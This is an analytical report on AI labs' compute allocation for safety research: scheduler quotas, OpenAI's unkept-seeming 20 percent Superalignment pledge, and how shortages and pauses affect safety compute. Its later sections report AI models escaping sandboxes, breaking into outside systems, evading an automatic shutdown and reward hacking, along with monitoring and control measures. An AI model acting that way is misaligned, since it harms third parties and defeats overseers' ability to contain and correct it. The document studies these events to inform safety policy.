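| Guaranteed allocation | 84,000 | 0 | 84,000 | 84,000 | 84,000 |
| Quota with borrowing and preemption | 168,000 | 4,700 | 163,300 | 103,800 | 84,000 |
| Lowest priority only | 126,000 | 7,000 | 119,000 | 29,800 | 0 |

In a quiet week with no competition for spare chips, the team does better with no quota than with a guaranteed 5 percent. That advantage is fragile, because the lowest-priority team's useful compute falls by three-quarters if three other teams also want the idle chips and all four share them equally. A real lab is likely to have this kind of competition. At Meta, over-quota experiments kept the training clusters full, and MAST allocated 98 percent of its GPU machines on average.

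A team with only the lowest priority gets no chips while other teams constantly want the whole cluster, as they might in the weeks before a launch. The team may need chips most in those weeks, yet its average allocation over the year could still look respectable.

In these cases, a quota with borrowing always gives the team at least as much compute as the guaranteed allocation. If the team had nothing to run for two days, other teams could use 24,000 GPU-hours that would sit idle under a guaranteed allocation. When the team needed the chips back, it would wait only a short time for the borrowers' jobs to stop, as long as nobody overrode the quota in a shortage.

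The lowest-priority team loses less than 6 percent of its compute if its jobs are interrupted once a day, but it would lose about a third if they were interrupted every two hours. With an interruption every half hour, a job that saved its work once an hour might never finish. At Meta, half of all uninterrupted stretches of GPU work lasted 20 minutes or less, although many of those jobs were probably short. Saving a checkpoint just before each interruption, as MAST does, would cut the work lost each time from 40 minutes to 10, and the team's weekly loss from 7,000 GPU-hours to 1,750.

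Labs can also promise a team a maximum delay instead of a number of chips. *Singularity* (2022), a paper on a Microsoft scheduler, outlines service tiers based on the fraction of full speed at which a job will run. In its illustrative figures, a 13-hour job would take at most 13.7 hours in the premium tier and 18.6 hours in the standard tier, while the best-effort tier has no limit. For a safety team with a release date to meet, a limit on the delay could be more useful than extra chips at an uncertain time.

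### Why equal GPU-hours can be worth different amounts

Waiting time is one reason that a total of GPU-hours can mislead. Compute that arrives a week after a model's release still counts towards the year's total, but it can't inform the decision to release. If the safety team in the example sets aside its other work for the 12,600-GPU-hour fine-tuning study, a guaranteed 500 chips finish it in about 25 hours, whatever time of day it starts. With borrowing, the study takes a little over 8 hours if it starts at the beginning of a quiet period and about 16 if it starts at the beginning of a busy one. At the lowest priority, it takes 8 hours from the beginning of a quiet period and 20 from the beginning of a busy one, and it doesn't run at all in a week with no idle chips.

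Whether a job can run also depends on how the chips are connected. At Meta, the network between regions carries about a tenth as much data as the network between data centres within one region. Ten groups of 50 chips in different regions could run ten small fine-tuning jobs at once, but they would be useless for a training job that needs 500 chips working closely together, even though they supply the same 84,000 GPU-hours a week as 500 chips in one place. Kueue can consider the network's layout when it places a job, according to Kueue's *Kubernetes-native Job Queueing*, but it can't speed up the connections between distant chips.

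Memory limits which models a team can study. A trillion-parameter model that fits on thirteen H100s would need twenty-five of the original version of Nvidia's older A100, which has half the memory. Spreading the model over more chips also increases the traffic between them. A team with a small quota of older chips may be unable to load the lab's largest model, however many hours it has.

Older chips are slower, too. Clusters accumulate several generations of chips as their owners add hardware. *StickyInvoc* (2026) describes a cluster with 567 GPUs of 18 models, the eight most common of which span eight years. An A100 can perform at most 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a little under a third as many as an H100. So 84,000 hours on A100s are about 26,500 H100-equivalent hours.

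A scheduler doesn't necessarily account for differences in GPU computing power. By default, Slurm measures a team's use in processor-core time and ignores the attached GPUs. Administrators can weight each resource differently in each section of a cluster. If they give every GPU-hour the same weight, a team on A100s uses up its fair share as fast as a team on H100s while getting less than a third of the computing power.

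If a safety team has 500 A100s on a cluster whose other 9,500 chips are H100s, it has 5 percent of the chips but only about 1.6 percent of the computing power. This difference matters for any promise a lab makes as a percentage, particularly since people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team have reportedly said that it got the company's oldest chips.

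## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute to alignment

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute to the problem of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Ten months later, both had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. People who worked on or with the team have told reporters that it never received close to 20 percent. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was still keeping the commitment.

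### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the pledge. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI announces a new team and says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Someone who read only that paragraph would conclude that the compute belonged to the team. Later, OpenAI pledges the same 20 percent, spread over four years, to the problem of aligning superintelligence, without tying it to the team. It calls the new team its main research bet but expects many other teams to contribute.

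The research plan depended more on chips than on people because OpenAI wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then run many copies of it. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), an interview from later that month, Leike said the team had about 20 people. He expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and probably no more than 100 within the four years. Beyond that, the team would grow by running more copies of the AI system.

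Leike also said that OpenAI chose 20 percent because the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but not so large that people would doubt OpenAI could deliver it and still train frontier models. Leike thought it might exceed all other investment in alignment combined. The figure was therefore based on what would be credible rather than on an estimate of how much compute the research needed. Leike said nobody knew how much that was, and that the team might use much less than 20 percent or have to ask for more.

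By "secured", Leike meant all the compute OpenAI could use at the time plus everything it had on order. Filan asked whether the team would keep roughly the same proportion as new chips arrived, and Leike said that depended on how things went. The pledge therefore covered a share of a fixed amount of compute, while OpenAI's total was about to grow very fast.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for starting small. It had tried GPT-4, then its best model, on alignment research tasks and found it not smart enough to help much. Leike also said the team still had a lot of work to do figuring out how to spend the compute wisely. If the plan worked, most of the demand for compute would come later, when a better model could run as an automated researcher.

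### What the team received

The roughly six people who spoke to Kahn in May 2024 all said the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute through the ordinary quarterly budget. One of them said OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

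Executives routinely refused the team's requests for flex compute while the team was still far below its 20 percent share. They may have planned to provide most of the compute in later years, but if so, nobody seems to have told the people planning the experiments.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

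Leike made the complaint publicly after resigning in May 2024, writing on X that over the past few months the team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". This is milder than the anonymous accounts, since it describes an intermittent problem and mentions no percentage, but it is the best evidence that the problem was real because Leike co-led the team and spoke on the record.

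Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a member of OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman. Altman soon returned as chief executive, and Sutskever never went back to work. The sixth source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the main cause was that the team lost its most powerful advocate. The sixth account is more damaging to OpenAI, because it would mean the company failed to provide the compute even while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was helping to run the team.

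A long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in the New Yorker in April 2026, supports the sixth source. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its passages on the pledge. In them, four people who worked on the team or closely with it put its actual resources at between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she did, one of the executives who decided the team's requests had never treated the 20 percent as something to budget for.

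A researcher on the team also told the New Yorker that most of the team's compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Tech Brew wrote in its summary of the investigation that all of it was on the oldest hardware. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

The estimate of 1 to 2 percent is plausible but rough. Team members would have known how many chips they could use, but they may have been less sure how many the company had. Some of the four may also have spoken to Kahn two years earlier, so the two reports may draw on fewer than ten people. Still, the reports agree that the team got a small fraction of the promised 20 percent. OpenAI could correct them by publishing the number of GPU-hours the team used.

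OpenAI gave the team two senior leaders and some compute, and let it publish, but apparently didn't change its budget to match the announcement. One heading in thezvi's post calls the whole effort fake from the start, which goes further than this evidence supports. The company still benefited from the promise. The announcement was partly a job advertisement, and Leike told the New Yorker that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool".

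Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026, might have revealed the team's budgets, but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Sutskever did testify about the team, calling its work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

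Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products. The Piedmont Exedra reports that OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether developing AI required massive amounts of compute. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This answer complicates the claim that the Superalignment team had too little compute, since the team's plan depended on large amounts of it. But the question was about AI development in general, and neither witness gave a figure for the team's compute in this testimony.

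A federal jury sided with OpenAI over Elon Musk (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its compute pledge.

### Whose compute it was

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Campbell testified that the team ended in late 2024, but May is much better supported because Kahn reported the disbanding within days. About two weeks after the resignations, Holmes wrote in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI explained the move as merging the researchers into its broader research arm.

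Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike with a long post. According to Kahn, they favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on how to make future models safe. This is a defensible strategy, but it moves effort away from the problem OpenAI had promised the compute for. The reorganisation also made the promise harder to track. The team's members had been able to compare their budget with the promised 20 percent, but afterwards anyone checking would first have had to identify the alignment work in many teams' budgets.

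In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research, and what steps it was taking to do so (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They requested the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could avoid giving one by answering yes. Their question was also less specific than the pledge, since it left out the words "secured to date" and referred to safety research in general instead of superintelligence alignment.

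NDTV (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in a letter that the company continued to uphold its promise. Kwon described the commitment as at least 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured, over several years, and said OpenAI had always meant it for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated the commitment on X on August 1, but he wrote "the computing resources" without limiting this to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

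The compute could therefore have been meant for the Superalignment team, for anyone at OpenAI working on the alignment of superintelligence, or for everyone at OpenAI working on safety. The opening of the announcement suggests the first reading. The later passage about the many contributing teams fits the second better, as does Leike's remark to Filan that the compute was for "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

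The third reading, which OpenAI adopted in 2024, has the least support in the announcement. OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and disinformation. A reader would naturally assume the 20 percent was additional too. If the company could count existing safety work, it might have met much of the pledge on the day it was announced without reallocating any compute.

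In practice the first two readings differ little, at least for the team's first months. Leike told Filan that the earlier alignment team's work on current models had passed to other teams and become a project of probably more than a hundred people, while its work on problems that did not exist yet was "basically what the superalignment team does". If hardly anyone else at OpenAI was working on aligning superintelligence, promising compute for that problem mostly meant promising it to the superalignment team. OpenAI could still say that it planned to spend the compute later or elsewhere, but it would be hard to argue that other teams were already spending the missing 18 or 19 percent on the same problem.

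### How much compute 20 percent was

Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's fleet allow a rough calculation of the pledge's size. The earliest is 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. OpenAI probably had fewer chips running when it made the pledge that July, but Leike's definition also included chips on order.

Twenty percent of 103,000 H100-equivalents is 20,600. Each supplies 8,760 GPU-hours if it runs for a year. The table below shows how many GPU-hours each of the three schedules that Kahn's source described would have supplied. The figures for the third schedule are based on an assumed 2 percent in each of the first three years and 14 percent in the fourth.

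| Schedule | H100-equivalents in use | Share of end-2024 fleet | Share of end-2025 fleet | GPU-hours over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20,600 | 5.3% | 1.2% | 722 million |
| 5 percent every year | 5,150 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 180 million |
| 2 percent for three years, then 14 percent | 2,060, then 14,420 | 0.5% | 0.1%, then 0.8% | 180 million |

Even on the most generous schedule, compute equal to 20 percent of OpenAI's total at the end of 2023 would have been about 5 percent of the total a year later and little more than 1 percent at the end of 2025. Murati may have been right that 20 percent was unrealistic in 2023, when OpenAI had few chips to spare, but the same amount of compute would have been a minor commitment two years later.

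Counting purchase orders could change these numbers a good deal. In the extreme case, if OpenAI had by July 2023 already ordered every chip it was using at the end of 2024, the base would be 386,000 H100-equivalents. Twenty percent of that is 77,200, or 4.4 percent of the end-2025 fleet. This is fifteen times the 5,150 chips under the lower schedule with the smaller base, and either figure could come from a reasonable reading of the pledge.

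The New Yorker valued the promised compute at potentially more than a billion dollars. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024. At that price, 722 million hours would cost about $1.4 billion, and 180 million would cost about $350 million. The $1.4 billion figure fits the New Yorker's valuation, so its sources may have meant 20 percent every year. But the match isn't strong evidence of that, because the lower schedule would also cost more than a billion dollars if the base included the orders in the extreme case.

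If the team had 1 to 2 percent of the end-2023 fleet, it had 1,030 to 2,060 H100-equivalents. That is a twentieth to a tenth of 20,600, and well below the 5,150 of the lower schedule. Even if the fleet had doubled by May 2024, 2 percent of it would have been 4,120, still less than 5,150. So on this base, the team was behind on both schedules that provide the same amount of compute each year. Only the schedule that leaves most of the compute to the fourth year is consistent with what the team reportedly received.

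The fourth year runs from July 2026 to July 2027, so OpenAI could still deliver the 180 million GPU-hours. If it had delivered none by December 2026, with seven months left, it would need to assign about 35,000 H100-equivalents to the work, or 2 percent of its fleet at the end of 2025. It may already have done more than that. To show that OpenAI has broken the letter of the pledge, a critic would have to rule out delivery this late, which the published wording allows.

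Compute delivered in 2027 would differ in value from compute delivered in 2023. It might be more useful for running automated researchers, which are far better now than GPT-4 was. But it would come too late for the experiments that the team had to drop in its first year, and too late to inform decisions about models that OpenAI has since released.

The team also might not have been able to use 20,600 chips at first. With 25 members, it would have had 824 H100-equivalents per person. At 1 to 2 percent of the fleet, it had between 41 and 82 per person, still enough for the team to finish the 60-run fine-tuning study described earlier in 6 to 12 hours if it put everything else aside. The refused requests are stronger grounds for complaint, because they show that the team had uses for more chips and could not get them. OpenAI could have kept its promise by offering the full 20 percent, and if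 the team had used only part of it, everyone else would have given up far fewer chips.

Altman's August 2024 version of the pledge, taken literally, would require far more compute. Twenty percent of all OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 349,000 H100-equivalents, 17 times the 20,600 needed to fulfil the original written promise. Anyone who hears that OpenAI gives a fifth of its compute to safety will probably picture something like the larger number.

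### What a checkable pledge would have to fix

Most of the dispute comes from terms that OpenAI could have settled in a paragraph in 2023.

The total compute is the easiest part of the pledge to specify. OpenAI could have published the number of H100-equivalents it had running and on order on July 5, 2023, and promised an amount in GPU-hours. A lab may not want competitors to know the size of its fleet, but publishing just the promised amount would be enough if an auditor could see the rest. If a lab prefers a percentage that grows with its fleet, it has to specify which compute the percentage applies to. In 2025, 20 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute would have been about 10 percent of its total compute.

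A four-year promise also needs a minimum for each shorter period, or the lab can put off nearly all of it. For 180 million GPU-hours, equal instalments come to about 11 million a quarter. If the lab expects the need to rise, as Leike did, it can publish a rising schedule instead. For example, it could provide 5 million a quarter in the first year, then 8, 13 and 19 million a quarter in the next three years, for the same total. With either schedule, the research team could plan its experiments, and outsiders could see within three months if the lab fell behind.

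The minimum should be available to the team on request, so that the team has no reason to run pointless jobs to protect its allocation. The lab would then report both the GPU-hours it made available and the GPU-hours the team used. A large gap might mean that the team had more compute than it needed, or that the compute came at the wrong time or in the wrong form.

A compute pledge needs to name the work the compute is for as well as the team, because a company can dissolve a team. OpenAI could have written that the compute was for aligning systems smarter than people, wherever in the company that work was done, and that work on current products did not count. Without that exclusion, many kinds of work could count as alignment. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", Tech Brew reports. Counting safety-adjacent projects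 would make it easy for a company to reach 20 percent.

A compute pledge needs a separate term for chip quality. If the New Yorker's 1 to 2 percent was a share of chips, and the team had only A100s while the rest of the fleet was H100s, the team had only about 0.3 to 0.6 percent of the computing power. OpenAI probably still had many A100s elsewhere in 2023, so the gap between the team's share of chips and its share of computing power would have been smaller. Stating the pledge in H100-equivalents corrects for speed but not for memory or slow connections between chips. The pledge could therefore also require that the team have enough chips with fast connections to run the lab's largest current model and, for some weeks each year, to retrain it.

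Someone outside the company also has to be able to check how much compute a safety team receives. The people who knew what the Superalignment team received had strong reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their vested equity, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back the equity of anyone who criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing the paperwork. In its reply to the senators, the company said it would not enforce the agreements except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other. Even with that threat gone, former employees can only report what they remember, whereas an auditor could use the cluster's records to report what ran on it.

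The most important term of a compute pledge is who can refuse requests for the compute. The executives who decided the Superalignment team's requests were also responsible for the models and products that needed the same chips. They could withdraw the pledge in practice by refusing one request at a time, without announcing it. According to the New Yorker, Altman had talked of endowing a prize before settling on an in-house team in the spring of 2023. The executives would have had no control over prize money paid to an independent fund, but the compute stayed in the ordinary budget, and they had to approve its release every quarter.

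A stronger pledge would let the team's leaders use the promised compute without asking anyone, so executives could not withhold it by quietly refusing a request. It would name the person or board that can suspend the arrangement, list the permitted reasons, and require the lab to disclose each suspension and make up the lost GPU-hours by a fixed date. Executives could still take the chips in an emergency.

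## Whether reserved safety compute survives a shortage

The most likely emergency is an ordinary shortage of chips. According to Axios, labs often buy compute before they know how much their customers will need. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that losing customers in the short term is better than bankrupting the company by overestimating demand, according to Tech Brew (2026). A lab that follows this advice will run short of compute whenever demand exceeds its forecast.

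There is a good deal of public information about how recent compute shortages affected customers, a little about how they affected research, and almost none about how they affected safety research.

### What causes a shortage

Anthropic's shortage in early 2026 came from a surge of customers. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February and more than $30 billion in April, The Decoder reports. Over the 90 days to April 8, the service that connects other companies' software to Claude worked 98.95 percent of the time, so it was down for about 23 hours. Established cloud providers typically maintain 99.99 percent, which would mean 13 minutes of downtime over the same period.

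A compute shortage at one lab can increase demand at another. The founder of Retool, a software company, preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because of Anthropic's outages. A rival's release can also reduce the compute left for research, because a lab that has fallen behind may start its next training run sooner or raise usage limits to keep customers.

Late data centers cause shortages too. If a lab has planned next month's work around a building that isn't ready, it has to fit that work onto the chips it already has. Replacement capacity is hard to find. The head of one cloud infrastructure company told the Wall Street Journal that buyers had already claimed all the power available through 2026, Tech Brew reports.

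A training run can also take longer than planned. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after it saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that engineers returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned the behavior. Repeating the discarded training takes roughly three more days of chip time, and any team expecting those chips has to wait.

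### Why the training run usually wins

A hypothetical lab has 100,000 identical chips. It uses 40,000 to serve customers, 30,000 to train its next frontier model, 4,000 to monitor that training run, 21,000 for other capability research and 5,000 for safety research.

Suppose an executive needs 1,000 more chips for customers. Taking them without warning from a 30,000-chip training run would stop the other 29,000 as well. If engineers took six hours to restart the run on the remaining chips, the lab would waste 174,000 GPU-hours, more than the safety team uses in a day. The smaller run would also be about 3 percent slower, so 90 days of training would take 93. If the new model would bring in an extra $2 million a day, the delay would cost about $6 million.

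Taking the same 1,000 chips from the safety team removes a fifth of its compute, but its small jobs stop one at a time and no release is delayed. Nobody can put a dollar figure on delaying a safety finding by a month, so an executive who compares only the visible losses will take the chips from the safety team.

This argument is a reason not to take chips from the training run for any other work, but it doesn't explain why safety research should lose chips before capability experiments, which are just as easy to postpone. It is also weaker if the lab can wait for a planned break in the run, when removing chips wastes much less. Some safety work does have a deadline, such as tests that inform a release.

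Protecting the biggest users makes a shortage far worse for the others. Suppose the lab's supply falls by a fifth, to 80,000 chips. If customers, the training run and its monitoring keep the 74,000 chips they had, 6,000 remain for teams that previously had 26,000. If those teams divide the remainder in proportion to their earlier shares, the safety team gets about 1,150. It loses 77 percent of its chips when the lab's supply falls by 20 percent, even though nobody at the lab decided that safety mattered less.

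### What recent shortages did to research

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI set new daily limits for some subscribers and wound down Sora, which employees had complained was a drag on computing resources, according to Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted the chips for coding and business tools. Altman also told staff that he would no longer directly oversee the safety and security teams, so that he could focus on raising capital, supply chains and data centers. The change may have made it harder for those teams to win a dispute over chips, but no public report shows that they lost any chips.

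The evidence about OpenAI's research in general is better. Altman described research lending GPUs to viral features, and employees described a shift towards ChatGPT, but neither account includes a figure for safety research. Most of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team's access to compute worsened after November 2023, but this followed a boardroom fight rather than a sudden loss of supply.

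Anthropic rationed customer usage during peak weekday hours, 8am to 2pm Eastern. It later agreed to use Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The announcement said the new compute would "directly improve capacity" for Claude's paying subscribers, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*. Anthropic immediately doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool and removed the peak-hours reduction for individual subscribers, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Researchers may have benefited indirectly, since moving customer traffic to Colossus would free chips elsewhere.

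Anthropic's research as a whole seems to have come through the shortage well, since most of the company's compute spending went to R&D even while it was rationing paying customers. The public figures don't show whether its safety teams' share rose, fell or stayed the same.

Outsiders don't know how a shortage affects research in general at Google DeepMind and Meta, let alone safety research. A surge in cloud or advertising demand could reduce the compute available to their researchers without anyone announcing a shortage.

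### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 is the clearest case of a lab putting safety ahead of a frontier training run. In July, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused research-cluster jobs that let frontier models run code or use tools with a route to the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

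On August 7, OpenAI added that it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, which had played no part in the breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI disclosed the wider pause on August 18. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026).

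The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI, whose operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second and whose revenue growth had disappointed some investors, according to Liu's *OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks* (2026), an article in Chinese. Altman said that new models were still coming soon but that the pause would affect later releases. Liu also reports that online commenters suspect labs could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders have little way to tell a real safety pause from a failed run, though OpenAI's disclosure of a real breach makes its explanation more believable.

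Altman told Heath that the slowdown had moved a significant amount of compute and researchers to alignment research and monitoring, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*. OpenAI didn't say how much of the compute went to each.

A pause in training can also interrupt safety research. OpenAI restricted jobs based on the model's capabilities, so the restrictions could stop alignment experiments as well as capability experiments. Many jobs had to wait until engineers moved them into more secure environments, and OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work first.

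Investigating an incident also takes compute. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI's investigation of the breach probably used $4 million to $15 million worth. At $1.95 per GPU-hour, that is about 2 million to 8 million GPU-hours, or 17 to 64 days of work for the example lab's entire safety team. If a lab charges an investigation like this to its safety budget, planned research could stop for weeks while the reported safety total stays the same.

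### What the 20 percent overhead covers

OpenAI's new monitoring system checks what its models do during training and testing and alerts staff to concerning behavior. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, though the share varies widely between jobs. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

This 20 percent overhead is the extra compute needed to run a safeguard on part of OpenAI's compute. It is separate from the 20 percent that the company promised to alignment research in 2023.

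The overhead can be much smaller, as it is at the example lab. Reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference, because the model has to attempt each task before the training program can reward it. If inference takes two-thirds of the 30,000-chip run, the lab is monitoring 20,000 chips' worth of work. The monitor therefore needs 4,000 chips, or 4 percent of the fleet.

Paying for a monitor doesn't guarantee that a lab can stop the monitored model. On September 20, another OpenAI model got around the restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

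OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided to start a new training run instead of resuming the one for the model involved, giving up at least part of the compute already used. About four weeks later, it said it had resumed frontier training with tighter security and no internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI used its strongest models to look for ways out of the new environment, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

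### Anthropic's response

Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training because its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during outside security tests. For several weeks, it stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. It also paused some hacking tests. Anthropic told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most reinforcement learning had restarted by the time of the disclosure.

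Anthropic had reported the first incidents on July 30, so the pause was probably under way when the company said in mid-August that it didn't need one. Both statements can be accurate, because pausing some training environments is narrower than pausing a model, but the earlier statement made the difference between the two companies look larger than it was. Anthropic didn't estimate its monitoring overhead or say what it did with the idle chips during the pause.

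### How a requirement differs from a research budget

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of models above a certain capability. A manager starting such a run must also find chips for the monitor. In a shortage, the lab can shrink the run, delay it or change the rule, but it can't leave the monitor out without breaking its own policy.

If safety compute comes out of a research budget, the safety team has to argue for it every quarter, and an executive can refuse without changing any policy. The training run goes ahead either way, so the people responsible for it have little reason to support the safety team.

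Anthropic created a similar requirement in April 2026, when it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training, so people who wanted to use an environment they had built had a reason to help with the safety work.

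A monitoring requirement reserves compute only for the work it names. If OpenAI stops a run, the monitoring compute for that run falls to zero, just when researchers may need more chips to find out what went wrong. OpenAI can also change its own rules, and it was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework that August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. A monitoring requirement is more predictable than an ad hoc pause, but it is verifiable only if someone outside the lab can check that the monitor ran.

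### How four reservation rules behave when supply changes

Exploratory safety research needs some other protection. The example lab could promise its safety team a fixed number of chips (5,000) or a fixed percentage of the fleet (5 percent). It could guarantee the team 5,000 chips that no other job may reclaim. Or it could leave the team's existing chips unprotected but give the team first claim on the next 10,000 chips to arrive.

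The table shows what the team gets if the fleet shrinks from 100,000 chips to 80,000 or grows to 200,000. The "overridden" column assumes that executives protect customers and the training run, as in the earlier calculation.

| Rule | 80,000 chips, rule kept | 80,000 chips, rule overridden | 200,000 chips, rule kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 5,000 | 1,150 | 5,000 (2.5%) |
| Fixed percentage | 4,000 | 1,150 | 10,000 (5%) |
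| Guaranteed allocation | 5,000 | 5,000, unless leadership cancels the guarantee | 5,000 (2.5%) |
| First claim on new capacity | 1,150 | 1,150 | 15,000 (7.5%) |

Safety compute can be reserved as a fixed number in a budget or as a guaranteed allocation on the cluster, and the difference matters when someone wants the chips back. If the reservation is only a budget line, executives can lend the chips to another team "for now" and then refuse to return them. To take a guaranteed allocation, they have to change the cluster's settings or cancel the guarantee, which the safety team would notice at once.

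A fixed percentage spreads the loss fairly, but how much the safety team loses depends on which total the percentage applies to. The team's original 5,000 chips are a twelfth of the lab's 60,000 R&D chips. If the lab had promised a twelfth of R&D compute and then kept all 40,000 customer chips running through the shortage, R&D would shrink to 40,000 chips and the safety team would get about 3,300 instead of 4,000. With a percentage of R&D compute, the team loses chips whenever the lab shifts them from research to customers.

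A first claim on new capacity gives the safety team nothing in a shortage, when no new chips arrive. During growth the claim is generous, perhaps too generous if a data center opens in stages. If only 10,000 of the expected 100,000 new chips are ready in the first month, the safety team gets all of them, and executives will be tempted to break the promise. The lab also has to say whether chips that replace lost ones count as new. OpenAI gave safety work a similar claim when it decided to move that work into its secure environments first, although the claim was to a place in the queue rather than a number of chips.

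The guaranteed allocation protects the safety team best in a shortage, and it can have little effect on everyone else. If all the other users share the loss in proportion, they have 75,000 chips instead of 95,000, a cut of 21 percent. Without the guarantee, everyone, including the safety team, would lose 20 percent. A 90-day training run would take 114 days with the guarantee and 112.5 without it. The guarantee seriously hurts other users only if the lab refuses to slow the run or limit its customers' use. The other capability researchers are then left with 1,000 of their 21,000 chips, and they will have good reason to question the safety team's exemption.

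A guaranteed allocation doesn't grow with the fleet. The lab could fix this by guaranteeing 5,000 chips and adding 5 percent of any increase in the fleet to the guarantee. The team would then keep 5,000 chips if supply fell by a fifth and have 10,000 if it doubled. If the larger fleet later shrank by a fifth, the team would still have 10,000 of 160,000 chips, or 6.25 percent. Leadership might reasonably want to lower the guarantee after a long decline, but it should have to do so at a scheduled review, not during a shortage.

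## How researchers and engineers are divided

A lab can guarantee a safety team 5,000 chips and still move the people who would use them to other work. People are also harder to count than chips, because one engineer may support ten teams, and a researcher may spend half a quarter helping with a launch while officially remaining on the safety team.

### How people join and leave a team

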